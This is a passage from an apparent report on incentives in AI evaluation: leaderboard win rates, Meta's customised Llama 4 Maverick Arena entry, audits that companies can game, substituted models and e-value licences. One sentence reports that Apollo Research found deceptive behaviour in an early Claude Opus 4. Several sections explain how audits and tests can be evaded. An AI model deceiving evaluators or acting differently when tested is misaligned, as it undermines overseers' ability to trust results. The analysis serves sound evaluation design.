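North's choice also depends on what it knows about South. Suppose North thinks South is equally likely to offer users 7 or 4. If North submits its version worth 5 to users, it has an even chance of earning 9, which averages 4.5. If it submits the version that is better for users, it earns 3 for certain. North therefore submits the version worth 5.

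| What North knows | What North submits | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| It has no rival | The version worth 5 | 5 |
| South offers 7 | The version worth 8 | 8 |
| South offers 4 | The version worth 5 | 5 |
| South offers 7 or 4 with equal probability | The version worth 5 | 7 or 5, from whichever developer wins |

North would submit the better version only if it thought South had more than a two in three chance of offering 7.

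With several uncertain developers, the result can be much worse. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if developers earn sufficiently more from versions that users dislike, there can be an equilibrium in which every developer submits the version that is worst for users. Each could improve its chance of winning by submitting a better version, but would earn too little from a win to make that worthwhile.

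The next table applies their results to five developers with five versions each. Each version's value to users is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only the winning developer earns anything.

| Situation | Average value to users |
|---|---|
| The evaluator sees all 25 versions | 9.6 |
| Developers know each other's versions | At least 9.2 |
| Developers don't, and the evaluator sets no bar | As little as 3.5 |
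| The evaluator sets a bar of 8.8, whatever developers know | At least 8.4 |

The bar works in either case because a developer with a version above it gains nothing by submitting one below it. With 25 versions in total, at least one clears a bar of 8.8 about 96% of the time. (A formula in the paper implies a minimum of about 9.6 instead of 8.4, but the last step of its proof contains an algebra error.)

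The bad equilibrium also requires a strong conflict of interest. Honest submission is more attractive if a version's value to users is unrelated to its value to the developer. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if a developer has many rivals and expects each of them to submit the version users would like best, doing the same is its best choice at least about 61% of the time. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) also reports a later result by Bechtel and Dughmi. An evaluator that knows how versions vary can get users close to the full value as the number of developers grows, even if developers can't see each other's versions.

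AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. North can see from a public leaderboard how good South's current product is, but not what South will release next month. Real markets also reward more than one developer. If North could earn half as much from second place as from first, its version worth 5 to users would earn it 4.5 even when it lost to South. North would earn only 3 by winning with the better version, so it would no longer have a reason to submit the better version.

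Competition and a bar help users only if the evaluator measures what users value. If people vote for a chatbot because it flatters them, North may respond to a rival's high score by choosing a more flattering version instead of a more useful one.

### Why win rate can reward similar models

So far, North has chosen among versions that already exist. The way an evaluator scores submissions also affects which versions developers build. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this effect when users can pick a different model for each task. Each model has a value on each task, and users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, so they usually pick the better model, but not always.

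In one example, an existing model is worth 5 on each of two tasks, such as coding and law. A developer building a new model has 12 points of value to divide between the tasks. A model's win rate is how often users choose it, averaged over the tasks. The table compares two designs for the new model, and the last column shows what users get when both the existing and new models are available.

| New model | Win rate | Average value to users |
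|---|---|---|
| 6 on each task | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 on coding, 0 on law | 50% | 8.5 |

Users gain much more from the specialist, because they can use it for coding and the existing model for law. But the generalist has the higher win rate. A model worth 6 on coding already wins 73% of the time there, so another 6 points can raise that rate by at most 27 percentage points. Taking those 6 points away from law lowers the win rate on law by 72 percentage points. A developer that cares only about how often its model wins therefore gains little from a large improvement on one task.

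Donahue and Raghavan prove that once a new model has enough total value, its developer maximises its win rate by making it equally likely to win on every task. A weaker model may win more often by specialising. For example, a new model with only 8 points to divide among tasks wins 27% of the time if its developer spreads them evenly and 48% if the developer puts them all into one task.

Developers that improve existing models face a similar incentive. If there are only two models, every vote one gains is lost by the other, so both developers gain most from a small improvement on the same task, the one where the contest is closest. Users would benefit most if the developers improved their models on different tasks.

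Improving a model can make users worse off. Suppose one model is worth 5 on a task and another improves from 1 to 4. Users now choose the weaker model by mistake 27% of the time instead of 2%, which raises its developer's win rate but lowers the average value users get from 4.9 to 4.7.

### Weighted win rate

Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying the probability that users choose a model by the value of its answer:

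$$\text{weighted win rate} = \Pr(\text{users choose the model}) \times \text{value of its answer}$$

This gives a developer credit for how good a winning answer is as well as for winning. In the example with 12 points, the generalist averages 0.73 × 6 = 4.4. The specialist scores almost 12 on coding and 0 on law, averaging 6.0, so the developer now prefers the specialist, which is the better design for users.

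The researchers prove that whenever a new model is strong enough for the win-rate result above to apply, users are better off under weighted win rate. When two developers are improving existing models, weighted win rate usually helps users as well. In one counterexample, model A is worth 74.3 and 16.45 on two tasks, and model B is worth 70.4 and 14.34. Ordinary win rate leads both developers to improve on the second task, while weighted win rate leads A's developer to improve on the first and B's on the second. Users gain about 4% less under weighted win rate.

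This can happen only if improving one model on either task would make users worse off. Users would do best if that model's developer made no improvements, but neither score rewards the developer for leaving it unchanged. Weighted win rate also scores a worthless answer the same as no answer, although users can mistakenly choose a worthless answer.

The researchers tested the idea on scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that grades conversations on 13 tasks, each out of 10. They took three weak models as the existing market and calculated how a developer would divide 120 points among the tasks for a new model. To maximise its win rate, the developer would give the model between 6.1 and 10 points on every task. To maximise its weighted win rate, it would give the model 10 points on 12 tasks and none on the other, and users would gain more overall. The researchers also compared pairs of existing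 models and found no pair for which weighted win rate gave worse incentives than win rate. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because users have little reason to combine models when one is better at nearly everything.

This exercise calculates the best choice for developers under each score but doesn't test whether they would make it. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the value of every answer. On a site like Arena, visitors would have to rate answers as well as choose between them, for example with one to five stars. Arena's founders chose paired comparison because strangers find it hard to grade consistently. If one visitor gives four stars to an answer that another would give two, weighted win rate could add more noise than information.

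Specialisation also only helps people who use several models. Someone who relies on one chatbot gets an average of 6 from either design in the example, but the specialised model can't help with law at all.

### What Arena and OpenRouter data show

This theory suggests that strong models should become more alike if developers mainly want a high win rate. In November 2026, Raman and colleagues looked for this trend in Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. They separated similarity in overall quality from similarity in what each model is relatively good at.

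Models have converged in overall quality. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times, so the gaps didn't shrink only because leading developers now list more models.

To study relative strengths, the researchers took each developer's highest-rated model in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They then adjusted for the developer's overall strength and the category's difficulty. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the category for English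 prompts.

If each quarter's result were an independent coin toss, we would expect fewer than one combination to last that long. Successive quarters aren't fully independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same for months, but some of these differences seem to be real. They became smaller later in the period.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across successive releases, for every 10 points further a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its score in that category rose by 4.8 more points on average. This pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Random error could produce some of it, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers' checks suggest that error doesn't explain the whole pattern.

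Raman and colleagues suggest why developers might stay different even if they all pursue win rate. In one of their examples, each of two developers has its own skill in which it gets four times as much improvement from investing as the other does, and in equilibrium each invests only in that skill. In another example, however, two developers with very different abilities end up with almost identical profiles, because both find it worthwhile to invest in the skill that counts for more in the score.

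Data from the model marketplace OpenRouter suggest that customers are using a wider range of models too. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers whose models were used, which gives more weight to developers with more traffic, grew 2.7-fold. But some of this traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically, and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use.

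These findings don't refute Donahue and Raghavan, because nobody can observe how different the models would have been under another score. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the patterns they found. Developers also respond to paying customers, who may reward a specialist model more than Arena's ranking does.

The narrowing gaps do make rivalry more useful to an evaluator. When the second-best developer is close behind, the leader risks losing first place if it submits a version that users like noticeably less. In mid-November 2026, only 4 points separated Arena's top two models, which left Google little room to submit a cheaper version that voters would have liked less. That pressure doesn't apply to qualities the votes don't measure, such as whether an answer a visitor liked later turned out to be wrong.

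## Checking that the tested version is the one people get

All the rules so far assume that North sells the version it submits. Suppose again that North has one version worth 8 to users and 3 to itself, and another worth 5 to users and 9 to itself. If nobody checks, North can submit the first, win the comparison and sell the second. North then earns 9, while users who expected a product worth 8 get one worth 5.

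### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. The launch announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, but didn't explain how that version differed from the downloadable one.

The score put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The disclosure was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported that the released model ranked second, then added a correction after noticing the phrase. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, attentive testers discovered that the two versions were different.

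Arena responded within days. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the downloadable version and said it was updating its rules.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's style control setting is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting on votes. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. By 12 April the downloadable version had its own entry, in 32nd place.

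The drop to 32nd place doesn't mean the released model was weak in general. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index covering subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. The two rankings measure different things and cover different models, but neither supports ranking the released model second.

In best-of-N selection, buyers at least get the version that earned the published score. People who downloaded Maverick didn't.

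Meta didn't deny the difference. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a news report on the case, quotes a company spokesperson who called the entry "a chat optimized version we experimented with". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to services still adjusting their software. Such problems may have hurt the released model in its first days, but they don't explain why Meta advertised another version's score.

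In January 2026 the case returned to the news when the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the same remarks and adds, in its own words, that the aim was to game the numbers.

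Both reports rely on the same interview, so they don't confirm each other. LeCun's account of what happened on Arena agrees with what Meta and Arena had already said in 2025. The plural "benchmarks" suggests a wider practice, but in the quoted remarks LeCun doesn't name any other benchmark or say which model Meta used for it. His position makes the claim worth taking seriously, but it is still one insider's account.

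### Arena's identity rule

After the Llama 4 launch, researchers quoted on the mailing list Nexa warned that nothing guaranteed a match between the version on the leaderboard and the one the public could use. Arena's policy now addresses this for developers that want a published score before their model's general release. Such a developer must meet these conditions:

- It makes the model available in Arena's direct chat.
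- It publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the public version. Arena's April 2026 policy already contained the same rule and sanction.

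To list the experimental Maverick before launch under this rule, Meta would have had to falsely confirm that it would release the same model. But the policy lists written confirmation only as a condition for early publication. When a developer tests a model privately and releases it before Arena publishes a score, Arena relies on the "preliminary" label and fresh votes.

The policy doesn't specify how Arena checks that two versions are identical. Its penalty is also mild. A developer that breaks the rule loses a score it had no right to, and its model can return after a new evaluation. By then the developer has already gained publicity from a high rank at launch.

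Votes cast after release provide a partial check, because a worse version should score lower. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes from before release and 3,000 from after. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points. If Arena accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the released version must be about 26 points worse for Arena to have a 90% chance of noticing.

The score could also fall without any change to the model. If North tested many versions and released the one that scored highest, part of that score would be luck, which new votes would remove.

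### What counts as the same version

Two products with the same trained parameters can give different answers because, for example, their system prompts or effort settings differ. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 that ran on the platform fal.ai separately from ByteDance's official service. In August 2026, it replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models it had been testing through fal.ai with scores from the models' native service.

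A developer can also update a product without changing its name. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older version of Grok's image model and kept the undated name for the current one. Dated names let readers see which version earned which score, as long as the developer tells Arena about each update.

Safeguards make it harder to tell whether the tested version is the one people get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that block some requests or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this happened on 9% of the tasks. Here the evaluator knew about the substitution and reported it beside the score.

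The effect on a ranking can be large. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two results for the model on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science:

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 93.18% | 2nd |
| Counts them as failures | 55.56% | 94th |

On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

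As the same article points out, a score without the safeguards describes a version that the public can't use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. The score without safeguards is useful for judging what the underlying model can do. A customer choosing a product needs the score with safeguards, along with the date of the test and the share of requests that the service refused or diverted.

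### How other industries check products

Makers of physical goods can also prepare a special sample for a test. An evaluator can avoid this by buying the product anonymously in a shop, as the US magazine Consumer Reports does. An AI evaluator can likewise open an ordinary customer account and test whatever the service provides. Arena does something similar when it evaluates a model through the model's public service. But the evaluator has to wait until the product is on sale, so it can't warn the first buyers.

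In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Buying the test cars at retail, or requiring them to be identical to those sold, would not have exposed this, because the cars in the laboratory were the same as those on the road.

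Researchers had found the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Since September 2017 the European Union has required a road test as well as a laboratory test for new types of car. An AI evaluator likewise needs to check how a product performs in everyday use, as well as whether the tested version is the one on sale.

### What an audit from outside can guarantee

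Many auditors can only do black-box audits, in which they send questions to a system and read its answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied what such an audit can guarantee if the company may replace its model afterwards. They assume the new model must repeat every answer the auditor has seen, because the auditor could ask those questions again.

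Their example is a fairness rule called demographic parity, which compares how often a system approves members of two groups. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, and the auditor checks 50 decisions from each. The bank could later install a model that repeats those 100 decisions but accepts everyone else in the first group and rejects everyone else in the second, or one that does the reverse. Depending on which it installs, the difference in approval rates between the groups could vary by as much as 1.8, on a scale from −1 to 1.

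For a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, Godinot and colleagues prove that this range is always

$$2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of each group that the auditor checks. In the example, each share is 10%, which gives 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The formula contains only the number of applicants checked in each group. A clever choice of applicants therefore gives no better guarantee than a random choice of the same size.

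The researchers extend the result to models that can fit any moderately large set of answers and still make few errors elsewhere. They also tested four simple types of model, with 500 combinations of settings, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. The more flexible the model, the less an audit of 10% of the data could guarantee. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for change.

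The experiments cover small models that answer yes or no, and the theorem describes the worst case. An ordinary random audit still gives a good estimate for the version the auditor tested, but it can't guarantee anything about a different version that the company installs later. Modern chatbots are far more flexible than the models in the experiments, so passing a fixed set of questions is weak evidence about a later version.

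One remedy is to keep access to the approved version and ask it and the version people get the same new, random questions. If the two disagree on 1% of questions and each always answers a given question the same way, 300 questions have a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. Godinot and colleagues argue more generally that regulators should have more than black-box access.

### An audit that hides which answers count

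A company may also change its answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta learned which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner library than they otherwise would have.

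Small changes can affect the result of an audit. Suppose an auditor checks 400 of a bank's loan decisions, 200 for each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. The bank can pass by changing two decisions, because each change moves one group's approval rate by half a point.

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers will count:

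1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of questions.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic code, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing to the owner which ones.
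4. The auditor calculates the result and compares a few answers with ones it has obtained separately, for example through the company's public service.

The company can't adapt its answers to the auditor's sample, because it never learns what the sample was. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect the company's trade secrets.

The comparison in the fourth step connects the audit to the product people use. If the company has changed *m* of its *N* answers and the auditor compares *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one change is

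$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

where *q* is the probability that the company can't tell a comparison question from the others. With 5% of answers changed, 50 comparisons and a *q* of 0.8, the chance is 87%.

The researchers applied this formula to three datasets, assuming the company wants to hide half of its approval gap. The table shows four of their seven cases, with 50 comparisons in each.

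| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal defendants, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Posts on Twitter, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is poor for the Twitter posts because the gap was small and one group made up only 8% of the data. Changing very few answers is therefore enough to hide the gap.

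The improvement in the table depends heavily on the assumption that the company removes the entire gap across the whole set instead of half of it. The researchers assume this because, by their calculations, the company would have to reduce the gap below zero in all seven cases to be 80% sure of passing. Removing the entire gap doubles the share of changed answers, which explains why the chance of detection roughly doubles when that chance is low. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that a company needs to make that many.

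The retrieval step takes little time. Retrieving one entry took about a thousandth of a second from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. Applying the method to chatbots is harder because they can give different answers to the same question. A single mismatch would not prove that the versions differ, so the auditor would have to compare many answers statistically. The agreed questions must also resemble what users ask, since the audit doesn't cover other uses.

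### Services that name one model and may run another

Many customers use a model through another company's service and can't see what runs on its computers. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service could profit by running a smaller model than the one it names, or a compressed copy of the right one. It could also reduce the model's reasoning effort or charge for more text than the model needed to produce.

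A customer can look for such a change by testing the service on questions with known answers. Suppose the named model is known to get 80% of them right. The next table shows how many questions a customer needs for a 90% chance of noticing that the service is worse, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| What the service runs | Correct answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly weaker model | 70% | 155 |
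| A slightly weaker model | 78% | 3,500 |
| The named model for 90% of requests, the clearly weaker one for the rest | 79% | 13,900 |

Counting correct answers ignores most of the information in a text. Cao and colleagues mention a more sensitive test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares the whole distribution of a service's answers with the genuine model's. With about ten answers per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Compression or software differences can also change the answers, so this doesn't show that the services were dishonest.

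The test needs answers from the genuine model for comparison. Anyone can generate these if the model's parameters are downloadable, but for a proprietary model the customer has to rely on the developer's own service. Another approach uses secure hardware that certifies which model it is running. Certification is stronger evidence than answers alone, but the company has to install the hardware and the customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

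### Making providers compete for the customer

Cao and colleagues ask whether a customer can get good service without having to detect substitution. In their game, a customer divides *T* questions among several providers, each with a public price. For each question, a provider secretly chooses how much to spend on the answer, and it can also overstate the length of the text it charges for. The customer sees how useful each answer is and decides which provider to ask next.

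Suppose that after paying the price, honest service from North is worth 8 per question to the customer and honest service from South is worth 5. The customer announces the following plan in advance:

1. **Test.** Each provider gets the same number of questions, and the customer measures the value of its service.
2. **Main phase.** The customer chooses the best provider, North, and tells it what the runner-up delivered. North keeps getting questions as long as its average value stays close to 5 or above.
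3. **First reward.** The customer sends each provider a fixed number of questions without checking the answers. North gets its share only if it completed the main phase.
4. **Second reward.** Each provider gets more unchecked questions, and the number rises with the value it delivered in the test.

In the reward phases, providers can spend as little as possible and charge as much as possible. The customer accepts this loss because the prospect of these profits makes it worthwhile for providers to serve honestly during the test. If *T* is large, these phases contain a small share of the questions.

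North's best plan is to be honest in the test and then reduce its spending until the customer gets only about 5 per question. The researchers prove that the customer's total benefit is at least

$$u_{SB} - O\!\left(T^{1-\varepsilon}\log T + T^{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *u*<sub>SB</sub> is what honest service from the second-best provider would be worth over all *T* questions. The customer chooses *ε*, between 0 and ½, to set the length of the test. The loss grows most slowly when *ε* is one third. Even then, a thousand times as many questions reduce the loss per question only about sevenfold, from a starting point of one million.

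The customer can't do much better than 5 per question. Cao and colleagues prove that no plan of this general kind can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the difference between 5 and 8. Their proof considers markets where South's quality stays the same and North's varies. To make North reveal its full quality in every such market, the customer would have to send it more questions than the customer has.

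The researchers simulated the plan with a million mathematics questions and three providers, each able to use three real models. They drew the answers from 2,000 recorded results per model. The strongest provider earned the most by following the predicted strategy, however its rivals behaved on average. The customer's benefit from that provider was then about 76% of what full honesty would have given.

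The plan protects the value of the service but doesn't guarantee which model the customer gets. North can run a cheaper model throughout the main phase as long as the customer does about as well as they would with South. That may satisfy a company that only wants useful answers, but a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model would still need a statistical or hardware check.

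The results also assume that providers don't collude and that the customer keeps its promise of unchecked questions. The first is a strong assumption, because North would gain if South performed badly in the test and could pay South to do so. The customer must also be able to judge the value of every answer, which is realistic for mathematics problems with known solutions but much harder for legal advice or creative writing.

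### Safety tests before release

Safety evaluators often test a version that differs from the final product because they start while the developer is still training the model. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because of its deceptive behaviour. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Neither Apollo's warning nor a favourable result on the early version could have supported a firm conclusion about the version customers received.

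An evaluator may also choose a different version on purpose. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do if someone got past them, so a good score for the complete product can't replace this test. But to learn how well the safeguards work, the evaluator has to test the complete product, including any filters and fallback models, as the Claude Fable 5 example shows.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes assessment a continuing duty. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess a model before putting it on the market and to send a report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to monitor the model after release and to update the report if a significant change undermines its conclusions.

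This approach avoids repeating every test after every minor update, but someone has to decide which changes are significant, and the developer usually knows about them first. A regulator can rely less on that judgement by requiring each report to identify the exact version and safeguards tested. It can then repeat a small random selection of the tests on the public service, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings.

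## Pass marks, licences and rewards for submitted versions

A test result matters more to a developer when permission to sell or money depends on it. A regulator may approve every version that clears a pass mark, and a large customer may pay more for a better score. Each developer then compares the cost of an attempt with what it could earn, so the rule for approval or payment affects which versions it submits.

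### Why a pass mark invites weak entries

Suppose North has a version that doesn't meet a regulator's standard, and the test passes such versions by mistake 5% of the time. If North makes 14 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%.

If an attempt costs *C* and approval is worth *R*, an attempt is profitable on average when 0.05*R* is greater than *C*, so approval must be worth more than 20 times the cost of an attempt. The same condition applies if North keeps trying until it passes, because that takes 20 attempts on average.

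*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with drug companies. A trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running a trial, so it would not run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. For this reason, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes ordinary statistical tests as not incentive compatible.

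The regulator could lower the false-pass rate to 0.5%, which would make the ineffective drug unprofitable again even in the $1 billion market. But a stricter mark also rejects more good products. In a standard one-sided test, an effective drug's chance of passing would fall from 80% to about 46%, unless the trial collected nearly twice as much data. If the mark is too strict, companies with good products stop applying too. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) works out how a regulator should balance passing bad products against rejecting good ones when companies decide for themselves whether to apply.

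Bates and colleagues also estimate what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of US drug approval, if the trials cost $50 million in total:

| Approval rule | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
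| One trial meets a stricter mark | 0.5% | −$45 million | about $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is best-of-N selection with two attempts. It is looser than usual US practice, but the researchers point out that the regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. Their estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and the regulator's judgement, all of which discourage bluffing.

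Submitting a model version for testing usually costs an AI developer far less than running a drug trial would. If a test costs $10,000 and approval is worth $10 million, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.1% to deter a developer from submitting a version it knows should fail.

### Licences that grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the single pass mark with a menu of licences. Each licence limits the profit a developer may make from its product, and the limit depends on the test results. The developer chooses a licence, pays *C* for the test, and may then earn up to the limit.

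The regulator offers only licences that are worth at most *C* on average to any product that fails the standard. To design them it uses an e-value, a score *E* that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the product fails:

$$\mathbb{E}[E] \le 1 \quad \text{for every product that fails the standard}$$

A licence worth *C* × *E* is therefore worth at most *C* on average to a developer with a failing product. That developer can't expect a profit, so it has no reason to enter. Bates and colleagues prove that any licence that leaves such developers with no expected profit must be worth *C* times an e-value.

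For example, suppose a chatbot must handle more than half of a regulator's tasks correctly, and North believes its version handles 70%. North pays $1 million, and its licence starts at that value. Each success multiplies the licence's value by 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. If the version succeeds exactly half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the licence is still worth $1 million on average at the end. If it succeeds less often, the licence's average value shrinks. If North is right about the 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.16.

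| Successes in 20 tasks | North's licence |
|---|---|
| 10 | $0.17 million |
| 14 | $5.2 million |
| 17 | $66 million |

A clearly good version soon gets a licence so large that it hardly restricts its developer. A version that succeeds 70% of the time typically reaches a $1 billion licence after about 84 tasks. One that succeeds only 52% of the time would need about 8,600 tasks, even with the multipliers that suit it best.

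North chooses the multipliers, so the regulator doesn't need to know how good North thinks its version is or how large the market is. Bates and colleagues show that a developer that could earn at most *R* does best with a licence worth *R* if the test result clears a certain mark and nothing otherwise. The false-pass rate at that mark is *C*/*R*, so with a $10 million test it would be 10% for a product that could earn $100 million and 1% for one that could earn $1 billion. North could get an easier mark by choosing a licence meant for a small market, but it could then earn only the smaller amount.

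This flexibility can help good products as well as deter bad ones. In one of the researchers' examples, the test is weak and the market is worth five times the test's cost. A fixed mark with a 5% false-pass rate would approve 26% of effective products, while the menu would approve 56%. If the market is worth 50 times the cost, the menu is stricter than the fixed mark and approves only 15% of effective products, but it keeps out ineffective products that would otherwise enter.

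The researchers prove that such menus give the regulator the best possible result in the worst case, when almost every potential applicant has a failing product. This standard is cautious, and a looser rule might benefit the public more if most applicants had good products.

The proofs also assume that developers know whether their products meet the standard. In the earlier example, a drug trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. A company that thinks its drug has only a 10% chance of being effective has a 12.5% chance of passing, so it gains $2.5 million on average by applying. If many such companies applied, 36% of the drugs approved would be ineffective. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a product whose effectiveness neither the developer nor the regulator knows. In that setting, the regulator directly limits the chance of approving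 an ineffective product and can subsidise testing.

### Testing until the results look good

A developer can also make repeated attempts within a single test by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. If North could stop as soon as its results cleared an ordinary 5% significance threshold, a version exactly at the limit of the standard would eventually pass.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the licences to this case. They require a score whose average is at most 1 for a failing product, no matter when the developer decides to stop. The running product of multipliers in North's example has this property. A failing product's score then has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a level *a*, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long North continues.

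The regulator can therefore pay rewards during the test and let the developer keep them. If it pays *r*<sub>j</sub> when the score first reaches *a*<sub>j</sub>, failing products stay unprofitable as long as

$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C$$

With a fee of $1 million, for example, the regulator could pay $0.2 million when the score reaches 2, $0.4 million at 4 and $6.4 million at 8. A failing product would earn on average at most $0.1 million + $0.1 million + $0.8 million = $1 million, the same as the fee. If the regulator instead paid $1.6 million, $0.4 million and $0.8 million at the same levels, developers would be rewarded earlier but get less for strong evidence.

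These guarantees cover one product with one continuous record. If North could discard a poor score and restart at 1 without paying another fee, it could give even a failing version unlimited chances to pass.

### Which standards licences can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. (This is not the Singh who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*.) A provider pays an entry fee, and the evidence then determines how much it may charge, up to a fixed maximum. The researchers ask when such a rule can keep out every provider that fails the standard while making entry profitable for every provider that meets it.

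They prove that this is possible only if the failing cases form a credal set, meaning a closed set in which any blend of failing cases also fails. A standard that requires a minimum average score satisfies this condition. A checklist may not. Suppose a chatbot must answer at least 70% of questions correctly in law and in medicine, and North has two versions:

| | Law | Medicine | Meets the standard? |
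|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 60% | No |
| Version B | 60% | 90% | No |
| A or B at random for each question | 75% | 75% | Yes |

If a licence depends on one randomly chosen question, its average value for the blend is halfway between its values for A and B. A licence that is unprofitable for both A and B is therefore also unprofitable for the blend, and for any single model that scores 75% in both subjects. The regulator can fail all such blends, but that shuts out a product that meets the standard. It can instead require an average of 70% across the two subjects, but then both A and B pass.

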